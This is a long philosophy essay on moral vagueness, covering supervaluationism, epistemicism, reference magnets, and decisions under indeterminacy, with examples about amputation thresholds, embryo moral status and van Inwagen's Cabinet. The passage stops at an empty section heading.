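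Her objection is that the shifty view lets us settle moral questions with surveys. Cheryl and her partner are agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. A linguistic anthropologist knocks on their door and leaves some thick folders of data on how their community uses "permissible". They happen to be expert philosophers of language. They work through the night and establish that every precisification compatible with this use allows the abortion, so they conclude, with relief, that it is permissible. A surgeon who was unsure about taking an arm could do the same. Such folders might well settle whether the apple is red, but it is hard to see how they could tell the surgeon what she wanted to know. (They might show that many sensible people would approve, which could be some evidence. But on the shifty view the data would settle the matter even if those people were poor judges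 of morality.)

Suppose instead that the father in Liberal speaks falsely, because small differences in use do not change what "permissible" refers to. Schoenfield calls this view rigid. Something other than the details of use must then keep the meaning fixed, and the obvious candidate is a reference magnet. But if one precise property is the magnet, "permissible" refers to that property and is not vague. If several properties are equally magnetic, we should expect use to determine which one the word refers to, so small differences in use would matter again. The word could be vague and also unaffected by small differences in use only if nothing that speakers did would narrow the choice between those properties.

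In that case, Schoenfield says, the vagueness does not come from the speakers. Following Elizabeth Barnes, she imagines a perfect language, which has only the words needed to describe completely and accurately how things fundamentally are. Vagueness is worldly if it would remain even for people who spoke this language and knew everything. A robust realist thinks a perfect language would need moral words. If no change in use could make those words precise, they would be vague in the perfect language too. So a robust realist who believes in moral vagueness must accept worldly indeterminacy.

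The realist could try to avoid this by becoming an epistemicist and saying that the cut-off is, for example, 712. But Williamson explains our ignorance of cut-offs by semantic plasticity, which brings back the shifty view and the anthropologist case. (*Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne 2022) defends epistemicism against arguments of this sort.) The realist might drop Williamson's explanation and say that we simply don't know the number, just as we don't know the number of stars. Schoenfield allows this but says it amounts to denying that there is any moral vagueness. She may be right that we shouldn't call this moral vagueness. But if there is such a number, a surgeon who gives the wrong verdict at 1,000 lives says something false, and Schoenfield's argument does not show that this cannot happen.

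If she is right that the indeterminacy is in the world, morality itself does not settle whether we may take the arm to save 1,000 people. As on Fine's theory, neither verdict is false. We can simply decide whether 14 is nice, because we left that open. A hospital could likewise decide to call amputations permissible from 1,000 lives upwards, but that would only give the word a new use, not make the amputations permissible. We would still have to ask what a surgeon should do when it is indeterminate whether amputating is permissible.

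Many philosophers find worldly vagueness hard to accept. Their best-known argument against it is a short proof that Gareth Evans published in 1978. Suppose it is vague whether *a* and *b* are one object. The object *a* has the property of being definitely identical to *a*. If *b* is the same object, it has all of *a*'s properties, including that one, so the identity is not vague. Some logicians reject steps in this proof. It also concerns vague objects, while Schoenfield claims only that it can be unsettled whether an act is permissible, which does not require the act or the surgeon to be a vague object. She offers no positive defence of worldly vagueness, and admits that readers who cannot believe in it may prefer to give up moral realism or moral vagueness.

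### Keeping the vagueness in language

Abasnezhad (2019), in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness*, replies that the anthropologist's folders could not settle a borderline case. If nearly everyone says that the abortion is permissible, the case was not borderline, and Cheryl did not fully understand how her community uses the word. If people are divided, the data do not help her decide. How large a majority would settle the matter is also vague. Abasnezhad compares Cheryl with someone who wonders whether a man of 195 centimetres is tall. We would doubt that this person understands "tall", at least in a community of ordinary height. If a man is borderline tall, learning that he measures 177.65746 centimetres does not help.

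This seems right about cases that really are borderline, but Schoenfield's couple discover that theirs was not. On our invented thresholds, a surgeon with 6,000 lives at stake may also wonder whether to take the arm, though the amputation is permissible on every precisification. The shifty view implies that a survey could reassure her. It would be odd to reply that she does not understand the word "permissible", since a competent English speaker can still be unsure about a hard moral question. Abasnezhad points out that surveys would not help if most people used moral words competently but were mistaken about the moral facts. But that possibility is incompatible with the shifty view, because use would then not fix which acts are permissible.

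Abasnezhad also accuses Schoenfield of begging the question against the rigid view by assuming that the vagueness of our moral words would carry over into a perfect language. The challenge is fair, but it does not by itself explain how words could be both rigid and vague in an entirely precise world.

Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, thinks that a realist of some kind can accept the shifty view. Wen mainly argues that use contributes to what a word refers to without completely determining it, much as people contribute to global warming without controlling how far the temperature rises. Wen models this on Evans's theory of names, in which a name refers to whatever dominates the information that people associate with it. "Madagascar" supposedly once referred to part of the African mainland. After Marco Polo misunderstood a report from Malay or Arab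 sailors, people came to associate other descriptions with the name, and it now refers to the island, though nobody planned the change. Wen suggests that speakers who apply "permissible" to different acts similarly add to a shared stock of descriptions, and that what the word refers to may shift in ways none of them can predict.

If this is right, the anthropologist's folders are incomplete. But Schoenfield's complaint was that facts of this kind seem irrelevant to Cheryl's question, not that she had too much control over the word or too little data. A historian's folders about misunderstandings and forgotten descriptions would be no more use to a surgeon who wants to know whether she may take somebody's arm. The shifty view also implies that when Darryl and the father in Liberal argue about 50 seconds, each may be right in his own sense, yet they certainly seem to be disagreeing about how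 to look after a child.

Wen concedes that the account may not suit a robust realist, and recommends a minimal realism on which "It is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "Genocide is wrong". A minimal realist can still say that amputating to save 10 people is wrong and that amputating to save a million is not. But this does not refute Schoenfield's thesis, which is only that *robust* realists must accept worldly indeterminacy.

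Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, offers robust realists a reply. He agrees that the anthropologist's data are irrelevant and that the father in Liberal means the same as Darryl. He explains this with conceptual-role semantics, the theory that a word's role in our reasoning fixes what it refers to. When we conclude that an act is wrong, we go on to blame the person who did it. "Wrong" refers to whichever property makes this step most rational. People in Liberal take the same step, so they mean the same by the word, even if they apply it to slightly fewer acts.

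The theory also explains how "wrong" can be vague. An amputation might have one precise property if it saves fewer than 50 people, and another if it saves fewer than 5,000. Blaming people for acts with the first property seems neither more nor less rational than blaming them for acts with the second. Perhaps the two are equally rational, or perhaps "blame" and "rational" are too vague for there to be an answer. Either way, nothing determines which property "wrong" refers to, and changing which acts we call wrong would not determine it either.

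Schoenfield considered a theory of this kind, which Ralph Wedgwood developed for "better than". She argued that if it is indeterminate which property plays the role, then the moral words of a perfect language will also be vague. Sud denies this. He imagines two words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One refers to the property of being an electron and the other to that of being a quark, but nobody has specified which is which. A language with these words describes fundamental physics indeterminately, but not because the world is vague. To find out whether the world is vague, we should consider a language whose words all have definite referents, even if nobody could speak it. Such a language could have a separate word for each precise moral property. These words need not have the same role as the English "wrong", since some of the properties might, for example, warrant very slightly more blame than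 others.

This seems to show that a word can be steady and vague without any vagueness in the world. Sud notes that the point matters beyond ethics. "Conscious" and "person" also seem to be steady and vague, so an argument like Schoenfield's would otherwise imply that the world is indeterminate about consciousness and personhood too.

But his realist needs a great many moral properties. On our invented thresholds, there are 4,951 precise kinds of wrongness that "wrong" might refer to. They may all be fundamental, or they may all depend on a few fundamental ones that no moral theory has yet described. Sud admits that neither option is particularly attractive, but points out that any realist who blames moral vagueness on language must already accept one of them. The surgeon with 1,000 lives at stake would then face an act that is wrong in 4,000 precise senses and not wrong in the other 951.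 She could know all this and still wonder whether to operate. Sud can say that "whether to operate" is just as vague, and that the surgeon has nothing left to find out. But a robust realist may have believed in moral properties partly because she expected them to answer that question.

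## When a human embryo comes to matter morally

Epistemicists say that an exact number of lives justifies taking somebody's arm, and that none of us can know what it is. This is hard to believe when each step is a whole life, and harder when the steps are tiny. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, takes an example with tiny steps from the philosopher David Manley. A single-cell zygote grows in an artificial incubator until it is a three-year-old child. Suppose that at some point we must destroy either the developing human or a cat. It seems that we may destroy the zygote, but we plainly may not destroy the child. The development lasts nearly 120 billion milliseconds, and it seems absurd that any one of them could make the difference. Dougherty asks whether individual strands of protein would have to bind together before the choice became wrong.

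A being could matter more than a cat and still lack full moral status, the status that you and I have. If the child has full moral status and the zygote does not, full moral status must also begin somewhere in the series. People who think we have it from fertilisation face the same problem, because fertilisation takes about a day, and we can divide that into milliseconds too.

The idea of a boundary we cannot see is old. Around 1705 the English philosopher Samuel Clarke compared right and wrong to two colours that blend so gradually that even a skilled observer cannot tell where one ends, but he thought right and wrong were still as different as black and white. His comparison shows how there could be a hidden boundary, but it gives no reason to believe there is one.

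### A contradiction from denying bivalence

Williamson tries to supply the reason in *Vagueness* (1994). He argues that nobody can consistently say of a borderline statement that it is neither true nor false. Suppose a doctor says it is wrong to destroy a certain nineteen-week embryo, which is Dougherty's example of a borderline case. Someone who denies bivalence about this statement starts with line 1, and Williamson adds lines 2 and 3.

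1. The doctor's statement is neither true nor false.
2. Her statement is true if and only if destroying the embryo is wrong.
3. Her statement is false if and only if destroying the embryo is not wrong.
4. So it is not the case that destroying the embryo either is wrong or is not wrong. (This replaces "true" and "false" in line 1 with their equivalents from lines 2 and 3.)
5. So destroying the embryo is not wrong, and it is also not the case that it is not wrong.

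Line 5 is a contradiction. Lines 2 and 3 look like truisms and the rest is elementary logic, so Williamson concludes that we must give up line 1.

Supervaluationists who use "true" to mean "true on every precisification" have already rejected line 2. Someone who believes in a third truth value can reject it too. If "Destroying the embryo is wrong" has the third value, then "The doctor's statement is true" is false, so the two halves of line 2 differ in truth value. Williamson can reply that these people are no longer talking about truth in the ordinary sense, but they may not mind that much. Pelletier and Stainton (2003), in *On 'The Denial of Bivalence is Absurd'*, examined the argument's logic and found it inadequate.

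Others accept that there is no gap between truth and falsity but still resist epistemicism. *Supervaluationism without Gaps* (2013) defends a "resolute" supervaluationism that keeps both ordinary logic and the truisms. Williamson had foreseen this position and thought that it collapsed into epistemicism, and that "nothing remains articulate" of supervaluationism once it has conceded so much. The paper argues that he was mistaken. If so, one can accept Williamson's whole derivation without believing in a hidden fact about the nineteen-week embryo.

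Crispin Wright is more dismissive. In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1995), he calls the best defences of epistemicism he knows, including this one, "merely tours de force". He too rejects truth-value gaps, but he holds that a case is borderline when two people can give conflicting verdicts and neither verdict is open to criticism. In a clear case, at least one of them must have fallen short in some way. So the doctor may say that destroying the embryo is wrong, and a colleague may say that it is not, without either being at fault.

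An epistemicist can agree that both doctors reasoned as well as anyone could, but must add that one of them said something false. Williamson (1996) argues in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness* that understanding what we say does not reveal whether it is true. This is obvious for claims about the number of stars, but less obvious for claims that use a word like "heap", which has only the meaning we give it. People disagree about whether "wrong" is more like "heap" or "star".

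### Why nobody can find the boundary

If there is a boundary, we should expect someone to have some idea where it is. Williamson explains why we don't, starting with an ordinary kind of inexact knowledge. Suppose a technician can judge an embryo's age by eye to within five days. She looks at one that is 103 days old and judges, correctly, that it is at least 100 days old. She does not know this, because a 99-day-old embryo would have looked the same and she would have made the same judgment. If the embryo were 110 days old, she could know that it was at least 100. Her knowledge requires a margin for error, meaning she knows something only if it would also have been true in the cases she cannot tell apart from the actual one.

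Suppose the technician checks the records and learns the embryo's exact age. She may still wonder whether destroying it is wrong. Williamson says the margin for error then concerns the meaning of the word "wrong", which could easily have been different, a feature called semantic plasticity. Countless conversations together fix where the word starts to apply, and if a few people had spoken slightly differently, it would have started to apply somewhere else. The margin cannot concern the embryo, since she knows all about it. And if destroying it is wrong, then presumably it could not easily have been permissible to destroy an embryo exactly like it in exactly these circumstances.

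Suppose that, given how we actually speak, "wrong" applies to destroying the embryo instead of the cat from day 100 onwards. Suppose also that slightly different use could have put the first such day anywhere from 95 to 105. (These numbers are invented.)

| Age of the embryo | With the actual boundary, at day 100 | If the boundary had been at day 95 | If it had been at day 105 | Can we know the actual verdict? |
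|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 days | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Yes |
| 97 days | Permissible | "Wrong" | Permissible | No |
| 103 days | Wrong | Wrong | "Permissible" | No |
| 105 days | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |

If we had used the word "wrong" slightly differently, its boundary could have fallen on a different day, but what we may do to embryos would have been the same. Suppose the boundary is at day 100. Someone who says that destroying the embryo is wrong at 103 days is then right. But she would have used the same words if the boundary had been at day 105, and they would have been false. She is right partly by luck, so she does not know. The borderline days run from 95 to 104, so the word's boundary could have fallen on any of eleven days, from 95 to 105. Nobody can know that it is at day 100, because it would have been there in only one of those eleven cases.

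Williamson (1997) points out in *Précis of 'Vagueness'* that the explanation also implies that we cannot always tell which cases are borderline. At 105 days she knows that destroying the embryo is wrong. But if the boundary had been at day 105, with the same five-day margin, she would not have known this. So she knows that it is wrong, but she is not in a position to know that she knows. For that, the embryo would have to be about 110 days old. Supervaluationists had trouble saying where the admissible cut-offs begin, but Williamson can say that this is something else we do not know.

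Domosławski (2022) calls plasticity the central component of the theory, and wrote a thesis to answer the puzzles it creates. Stephen Kearns and Ofra Magidor accept, at least for the sake of argument, that vague words have sharp boundaries, but they deny that plasticity explains why we can't find them. They argue that someone can know something even if her words could easily have expressed a falsehood. Suppose, for example, that last night a society of ornithologists came within one vote of transferring the name "robin" to another species. This morning a girl who has heard nothing about it sees a robin and says "That's a robin". If ordinary speakers' words mean what the experts use them to mean, then had the vote gone the other way, she would have said the same words and been wrong. Yet she seems to know that it is a robin.

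If Kearns and Magidor are right, there may still be a boundary, but Williamson has not shown why we could not know where it is. This is awkward for epistemicism, because the natural explanation of why nobody has found the millisecond at which an embryo comes to matter morally is that there isn't one.

Many people also find it incredible that something as messy as our use of "wrong" could pick out a single millisecond. Williamson concedes that there is no algorithm for calculating what a word means from how people use it. Weatherson, who is not an epistemicist, points out that his own side has a similar problem, because anyone who sorts statements into true, false and indeterminate also has to explain how use fixes the boundaries between them.

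### What a superior mind could know

Williamson allows that a case that is borderline for us may not be borderline for "creatures with cognitive powers far greater than any we can imagine", so he does not claim that borderline cases are unknowable in principle. Better eyesight would shrink the technician's margin for error, but in the moral case a superior mind would need a finer grasp of what makes our words mean what they do.

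In *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, John Hawthorne describes what this would involve. The being, as Hawthorne imagines it, surveys how people talk in far more detail than any anthropologist could, along with the physical environment in which they talk. It also knows exactly how all this determines what each word refers to. We could then learn the answer by asking, provided its record on questions we can check gave us reason to trust it. (A being that talked with us a great deal might also move the boundary slightly, since its own use of "wrong" would count.)

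This is perhaps the clearest practical difference between the two main theories. If the nineteen-week embryo is a borderline case and supervaluationism is true, the being can tell us only that our language leaves the matter open. If epistemicism is true, the being could tell us that the doctor was right and her colleague wrong, and perhaps a sufficiently powerful AI system could too.

### Whether morality can have hidden boundaries

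People who can accept that "bald" has an unknowable boundary may still think that "permissible" cannot have one. Hawthorne answers several arguments for this view, including Schoenfield's argument that epistemicism would let Cheryl settle whether her abortion is permissible by reading an anthropologist's folders on word use. Hawthorne replies that she could not, because there is no algorithm that takes her from use to meaning. He adds that the folders could at best tell her which property "permissible" stands for, and she would still have to find out whether the abortion has it. Similarly, someone may know that "gold" stands for the element with atomic number 79 without knowing whether her ring is gold.

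A superior mind could close both gaps. Hawthorne thinks that if Cheryl were convinced such a mind knew everything relevant, she would regard her question as settled. Perhaps, but I doubt this removes the whole worry. If "permissible" is plastic, it stands for one of many very similar properties, and none of them need have what Dougherty, discussing a related theory, calls a "special ethical glow". If people had used the word a little differently, it would have stood for a property that ended a day later. Cheryl may reasonably ask why she should care so much about the property it happens to stand for.

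Dougherty and the philosopher Cristian Constantinescu object that moral truths must be able to guide us, and that a truth nobody can know cannot do so. Dougherty asks how much, to the cent, you must spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be punctual. If the minimum is $35.41, no amount of moral reflection would reveal it. Constantinescu argues that a reason for acting must be one we could recognise if our powers of reasoning were as good as possible.

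Hawthorne replies that epistemicism is not to blame. We may destroy the zygote, and we may not destroy the child. Ordinary logic then tells us that at some millisecond we may and at the next we may not. Nobody can know which millisecond this is, so there is a moral truth that nobody can know. Supervaluationists accept every step of this argument. Anyone who rejects the conclusion should say which step is mistaken and what logic to use instead, which Dougherty and Constantinescu do not do. (Wright is one of those who do give up part of ordinary logic in order to keep moral truths knowable.)

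The reply is a little hasty, because a supervaluationist does not think there is a particular last millisecond that we don't know. For her, the unknowable truth is just that some millisecond or other is the last. The objectors may have had only hidden facts in mind, in which case the problem does come from epistemicism.

But Hawthorne also denies that unknowable truths are useless. We can know that an act has a serious chance of being wrong, fear this, and take precautions. A clinic that knows the boundary falls between day 95 and day 105, but not where, can stop at day 80. We may also be able to know a fact under one description but not under another. Williamson's example is the number 73, which might be both "the greatest prime number much less than 100" and "the prime number between 72 and 78". We can work out which number it is only from the second description.

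(For the same reason, there is little point in Cheryl's agonising for weeks over a case she knows to be borderline, since she knows that she won't find the answer. She may still be worried that the abortion is wrong.)

### Blame for a millisecond

Constantinescu also argues from justice. Suppose two clinics each destroy an embryo to save a cat. The second clinic's embryo is a millisecond older, and the boundary falls between the two. The first clinic has then acted permissibly and the second wrongly, so it seems we should blame only the second. But it would be unjust to treat them so differently because of a millisecond. Constantinescu concludes that moral properties do not have sharp boundaries.

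Hawthorne again points out that ordinary logic is enough to produce two such clinics. He also rejects Constantinescu's general principle that a tiny difference in the underlying facts can never make a large difference to anything that depends on them. Fifty perfectly flat tabletops are physically almost the same as fifty with minute bumps, but none of the second fifty is perfectly flat.

Hawthorne thinks epistemicists have two ways to say how much blame each clinic deserves. One is to say that "permissible" stops applying at a definite point, although the things we care about, such as how bad the act is and how much blame is fitting, change smoothly. He compares this with someone who has always wanted a fantastic kitchen and improves hers little by little until a tiny bit of extra sparkle makes it fantastic. It would be silly to say that she should have felt a sudden leap of pride at that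 moment. He seems to prefer this answer, at least in many cases, and it fits well with plasticity, because nothing is special about the exact place where a plastic word stops applying.

Alternatively, epistemicists can say that the fitting amount of blame does jump at the boundary, but not by much. The second clinic has a partial excuse, because it did not know that it was acting wrongly. The first did not know that it was acting permissibly, and a clinic that goes so near the boundary probably lacks a steady disposition to stay within it.

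Dougherty, following the philosopher Theodore Sider, thinks that on either answer epistemicists must attach less importance to the difference between permissible and impermissible acts than most of us do. If the boundary is at day 100, someone who says on day 103 that we may destroy the embryo is simply mistaken. But her mistake may be hardly any worse than saying the same thing on day 99, when she would have been right.

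### If "wrong" has a magnet

So far we have assumed that the meaning of "wrong" shifts easily. A robust realist may instead think that the word has a reference magnet. On the simplest view of this kind, which Hawthorne calls "classical magnets", "wrong" refers to a single natural moral property and would still refer to it if people used the word slightly differently.

If so, we may still not know where the boundary lies, but plasticity would not be the reason. We would be more like someone who can't tell a rod's length to the nearest nanometre by looking. Hawthorne points out that "wrong" would then not be vague by Williamson's standards, even though it would look just as vague to us.

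Consciousness illustrates how such a boundary might matter. Hawthorne finds it tempting to think that "conscious", in the sense of having any experiences at all, picks out something so basic that tiny changes in use would not make the word refer to anything else. There might then be a first millisecond at which the human in the incubator is conscious. The physical change would be tiny, but it would bring about something new and important, and we could no longer complain that nothing happened at that moment to justify a jump in moral status. (This could be where some moral status begins. It would hardly put the embryo above the cat, which is conscious too.)

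Which mistakes are possible also depends on whether "wrong" is plastic or has a magnet. Suppose everyone in some community agrees that we may destroy embryos until day 200. If "wrong" is plastic, they may be right in their own sense of the word, like the father in Liberal, but if it has a magnet at day 100, their cutoff is 100 days too late.

But magnets have limits. Hawthorne imagines people's use of "morally good" drifting until they apply it only to things made of gorgonzola. At some point the phrase must have stopped referring to moral goodness, however strong the magnet. There may also be more than one magnet. Dougherty describes Jasmine, a great ape who is an ancestor of all living orangutans but differs slightly from them genetically. A group that includes her seems just as natural as one that leaves her out, so nothing settles whether "orangutan" applies to her. If there are several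 equally natural properties near the boundary of "wrong", a realist who relies on magnets faces indeterminacy again.

### Bivalence without a single cut-off

Most epistemicists admit that a sharp boundary is hard to believe in, but think the alternatives are worse. Watson (2026), in *Vagueness: Two Myths*, argues that they do not need one. They can hold that every borderline statement is true or false without holding that a line separates the true ones from the false ones.

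Watson asks us to imagine wallpaper that fades from black on the left to white on the right. The middle looks grey from a distance, but a dot-matrix printer has produced it entirely from black and white dots, and no line separates the black dots from the white ones. Watson then supposes that the dots are infinitely small, so that no magnifying glass would reveal an edge. He thinks that "fast", "bald" and "brave" work this way. Meaning depends on use, and people use these words chaotically in borderline cases, so the cases where the words truly apply are scattered chaotically too. One man may be bald even though he has slightly more hair than another man who is not.

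On this picture, Watson can keep part of the intuition that a tiny change never makes a difference. He thinks we confuse that intuition with a weaker claim. "Dogs bark" is true although some dogs do not, and "A speed a tiny bit different from a fast one is still fast" may be true in the same way. Since the weaker claim allows exceptions, we cannot use it to build a sorites.

This has some appeal for baldness, which depends on how the hair is arranged as well as how much of it there is, but it has a strange result for the embryo. In the borderline weeks, destroying the embryo would be wrong at one moment, permissible a moment later and then wrong again, although the embryo had only become more developed. Most of us, whatever we think about abortion, are sure that if it is wrong to destroy an embryo for the sake of a cat, it does not become permissible merely because the embryo has grown. Watson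 keeps this principle for clear cases but gives it up for borderline ones. His theory would also allow that a hospital may amputate an arm to save 1,000 people but not to save 2,000, a claim that supervaluationists could at least call false.

His view also leaves at least one sharp point. If it is never wrong to destroy the very earliest embryos, there is a latest time before which it is never wrong, and the scattered moments at which it is wrong begin there. He could avoid this by scattering a few such moments all the way back to the zygote, but then it would sometimes be wrong to destroy a single cell instead of a cat.

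### Whether epistemicism covers open texture

The incubator also raises a question of open texture. Some people think that we acquire full moral status at birth. A baby normally starts to breathe at about the time it leaves its mother's body, so nobody has had to decide which of the two counts as birth. But the child in the incubator might breathe for a month before anyone takes it out. Past use of "born" doesn't obviously settle whether it was born at the beginning or the end of that month.

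Williamson's 1994 book discusses open texture in a chapter on the history of the subject, before he defends his own theory, which is about vagueness. But Waismann described open texture as "something like *possibility of vagueness*", and if he was right, an unforeseen case is just a borderline case that has not turned up yet. Williamson's argument that denying bivalence leads to a contradiction also doesn't depend on a scale. It works as well for "The child has been born" as for "Destroying the embryo is wrong", as long as the speaker has said something. An epistemicist can therefore say that the child has either been born or not, and deny that any word has open texture in Shapiro and Roberts's sense.

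Plasticity may explain our ignorance here too. Perhaps "born" would have covered the breathing child if people had talked slightly differently about difficult deliveries. But then a small change in use would have moved the boundary by a whole month at once, because no other criterion falls between the two.

Use may also favour neither criterion. When the borderline cases are a stretch of days, an epistemicist can say that our untidy habits of use together fix a boundary somewhere within it. That is less convincing if every past case fits both criteria equally well, as every birth fitted both criteria for "mother" before doctors could transfer embryos. Williamson answers that a statement is false by default, unless use does enough to make it true. According to Weatherson, Williamson thinks people believe in a third category besides true and false only because they respect a "mythical symmetry"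 between truth and falsity.

The default gives a definite result for "born". Use does not make it true that the breathing child has been born, so the child has not been born. The result for "mother" is odder, though not contradictory. Past use does not make it true that Anna Johnson was the boy's mother, or that Crispina Calvert was, so in the ordinary sense of the word he had no mother, and anyone who said otherwise was mistaken.

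The default to falsehood fails for "permissible" and "impermissible". Suppose our use of these words supports applying neither to an unforeseen act. By default, "This act is permissible" and "This act is impermissible" are then both false. But an act is impermissible exactly when it is not permissible, so the two statements cannot both be false.

The natural repair is to apply the default only to the more basic word, but then what we may do would depend on which word we define first, and that can't be right. The repair works for "born" and "unborn", because "unborn" just means "not yet born". "Impermissible" looks as if it comes from "permissible" in the same way, and if it does, every such act is impermissible. But we could just as well treat "wrong" as the basic word, since it means much the same as "impermissible" and has no prefix, and define "permissible" as "not wrong". Every such act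 would then be permissible.

Watson's version has the opposite problem. To explain what makes borderline statements true, he imagines a jury of ideally competent speakers who consider each statement separately. A statement is false if they agree that it is false, and true otherwise. But if the jurors cannot agree about the unforeseen act, they will not agree that "It is permissible" is false or that "It is impermissible" is false, so both statements are true. Watson offers the jury only as an aid to the imagination and might replace it with something better, but he too would need a rule that does not depend on which word the jury considers first.

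An epistemicist could reply that exact ties between candidate meanings never happen, because something in our use of a word will always favour one of them. But ties seem to happen in mathematics. Mathematicians use "*i*" for a square root of −1, and −*i* is also a square root of −1. If we exchanged the two everywhere, every theorem would still be true, so nothing mathematicians say about *i* as a number favours one root over the other. We use moral words in a far less orderly way, so perhaps something always does favour one meaning. Even so, it is hard to believe that how we treat an unforeseen kind of being should depend on which meaning some forgotten conversation happened to favour.

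She could also say that a moral fact breaks the tie, as a reference magnet would. A verdict on the unforeseen act could then be false for a reason related to morality. But this answer would rely on robust realism, and Williamson's argument for bivalence does not show that such a magnet exists.

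## Saving money for a future person who may not be you

Whether a hidden fact exists may matter even if nobody can ever find it. People have to act in borderline cases, and what they should do may depend on whether they are ignorant of a fact or there is no fact to know. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) works through the choice of a man whose own survival is in question.

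The story uses the Cabinet, an imaginary machine devised by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha walks in, the machine disrupts his body and mind, and a person called Omega walks out. A slight disruption would leave Alpha alive, and a violent enough one would destroy him and put somebody new in his place. The operators have set the machine between these extremes, so that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Omega is Alpha. Perhaps Omega keeps only some of Alpha's memories and plans.

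Before Alpha goes in, a broker offers him an investment that costs $100 now and will pay Omega thousands of dollars. If he refuses, he can spend the $100 on a last party. Alpha is completely selfish, but he cares about his own future as well as the present. He would invest if he were certain that he would be Omega, and have the party if he were certain that he would not.

Williams counts Alpha's life up to the Cabinet as −100 and adds 100 for further years of life, 100 for the riches and 10 for the party.

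| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

### If there is a hidden fact

A second machine is instead equally likely to leave Alpha unharmed or to destroy and replace him. The usual advice is to choose the option with the higher expected value, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. For investing, this is half of 100 plus half of −100, or 0. For refusing, it is half of 10 plus half of −90, or −40. Alpha should therefore invest. He does not need to know the exact odds, because investing is better whenever his chance of surviving is above one in ten.

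He also has a reason to seek evidence. If a technician could tell him in advance what the machine would do, he would invest if told he would survive and refuse if told he would not. His expected value would then be half of 100 plus half of −90, or 5, compared with 0 if he invests without knowing, so the information is worth half as much to him as a party.

An epistemicist can treat the Cabinet in the same way, since he thinks that Omega either is Alpha or is not. If Williamson is right, only a superior mind could tell Alpha which, but its answer would be worth paying for, whereas if the matter is indeterminate, no such answer exists. Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, notes that wondering, hoping and gathering evidence all seem out of place once we know there is no fact.

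### If there is no fact

Alpha can still fill in both columns of the table, but he has no probabilities to combine them with. He could treat the indeterminacy as an even chance. He would then accept an offer if the riches were worth more than 20 to him and reject it if they were worth less. Williams thinks this sort of policy suits an epistemicist, or someone who believes that truth comes in degrees and that it is half true that Omega is Alpha, but other people need a different one.

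Always refusing does not seem right either. If Alpha would refuse however much Omega stood to receive, he would be treating Omega as a stranger, and if he would invest however little Omega stood to receive, he would be treating Omega as himself. (This assumes that a selfish person cares about who will be *him*. Parfit denied that identity is what matters in survival, and if he was right, Alpha might care about Omega to some extent without settling who Omega is.)

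Under the remaining policy, Alpha might invest today but refuse tomorrow if the operators wiped his memory and asked him again. Williams builds a theory on which this policy would be rational, though he does not claim to prove that it is the right one. The theory starts from a rule called Caprice, which allows any option that is best on at least one precisification. Investing is best on the precisifications on which Omega is Alpha, and refusing is best on the others, so Alpha may do either. Williams adds that Alpha should choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of precisifications that favour it.

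One may object that these chances do not depend on how much is at stake. If half of the precisifications make Omega Alpha, Alpha will refuse half of the time, even if the broker offers Omega a million times as much. Williams can correctly reply that Alpha would get none of this money on the precisifications where Omega is someone else. But on those where Omega is Alpha, Alpha gives up a vast fortune for a party, and it would be odd if the size of that loss made no difference to what he should do.

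### How two permitted choices add up to a sure loss

Suppose Alpha invests. The broker then offers to return $50 if Alpha cancels the contract, which would leave Omega with nothing. Alpha could spend the $50 on a mediocre party, worth 5.

| | If Omega is Alpha | If Omega is someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse at the start | +10 | −90 |
| Invest and keep the contract | +100 | −100 |
| Invest and then cancel | +5 | −95 |

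If Omega is someone else, cancelling is better than keeping the contract, so Caprice allows Alpha to cancel, just as it allowed him to invest. But if he invests and then cancels, he ends up 5 worse off than if he had refused at the start, whoever Omega is. If he tossed a fair coin for each choice, this would happen a quarter of the time.

Alpha's two choices were wrong together, although neither was wrong by itself, rather like those of the hospital that would take an arm to save 1,000 people but not to save 2,000. Each choice was best on some precisification, but there is no precisification on which both were best. One could avoid this by applying Caprice to whole sequences of choices, but people can't decide in advance what they would do in every situation they might face.

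Williams therefore suggests that Alpha keep a score. When he invests, he rules out every precisification on which investing was the worse option, and from then on he consults only those that remain. Omega is Alpha on all of these, so cancelling would cost him 95, and he must turn the broker down. Someone who treats the indeterminacy as an even chance would keep the contract without this rule, because keeping it has an expected value of 0 and cancelling has one of −45.

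The score might only keep Alpha's actions consistent, while he remains as undecided about Omega as before. Or Alpha might make up his mind and come to believe that Omega will be him, although he knows he has no grounds for it. Williams is attracted to the second idea, which he calls mind-making, partly because of a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga.

In Elga's puzzle, the broker offers Alpha what looks like free money, a few extra dollars (worth 1) for putting off his decision by five minutes. Alpha knows that if he waits, he will choose at random. If Omega is Alpha, waiting has an expected value of 56, while investing at once is worth 100. If Omega is someone else, waiting has an expected value of −94, while refusing at once is worth −90. Waiting is not best on any precisification, so Caprice forbids Alpha to accept the offer.

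Williams replies that Alpha may assume he will act rationally in five minutes. If Omega is Alpha, it will be rational to invest, so waiting will bring him 101. If Omega is someone else, it will be rational to refuse, so waiting will bring him −89. On this assumption, waiting is best either way. But the reply requires Alpha to be certain, on each precisification, how a choice will turn out, even though he knows he will make it at random.

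The answer also doesn't help if the broker pays Alpha to toss a coin instead of waiting. He cannot assume that the coin will land on the rational option, so the values are again 56 and −94. He therefore may not toss it, though he may choose arbitrarily himself. Williams calls this preference for deciding in person "both intriguing and puzzling". The same reasoning would count against the weighted lottery that Sorensen suggested for judges.

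We can also compare the scoring rule with how people behave when led through a sorites. If a woman is shown 99 borderline colour patches between red and orange, and has to say of each in turn whether it is red, each yes rules out one possible cut-off. After 90 yeses, only ten cut-offs are left, and nine of these make the next patch red, so she will probably say yes again, although the patch is distinctly orange. This fits the pressure people feel to keep saying yes. But Williams admits that people who finally say "not red" often take back their last few answers, which his rule does not allow.

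### The patient who may already be dead

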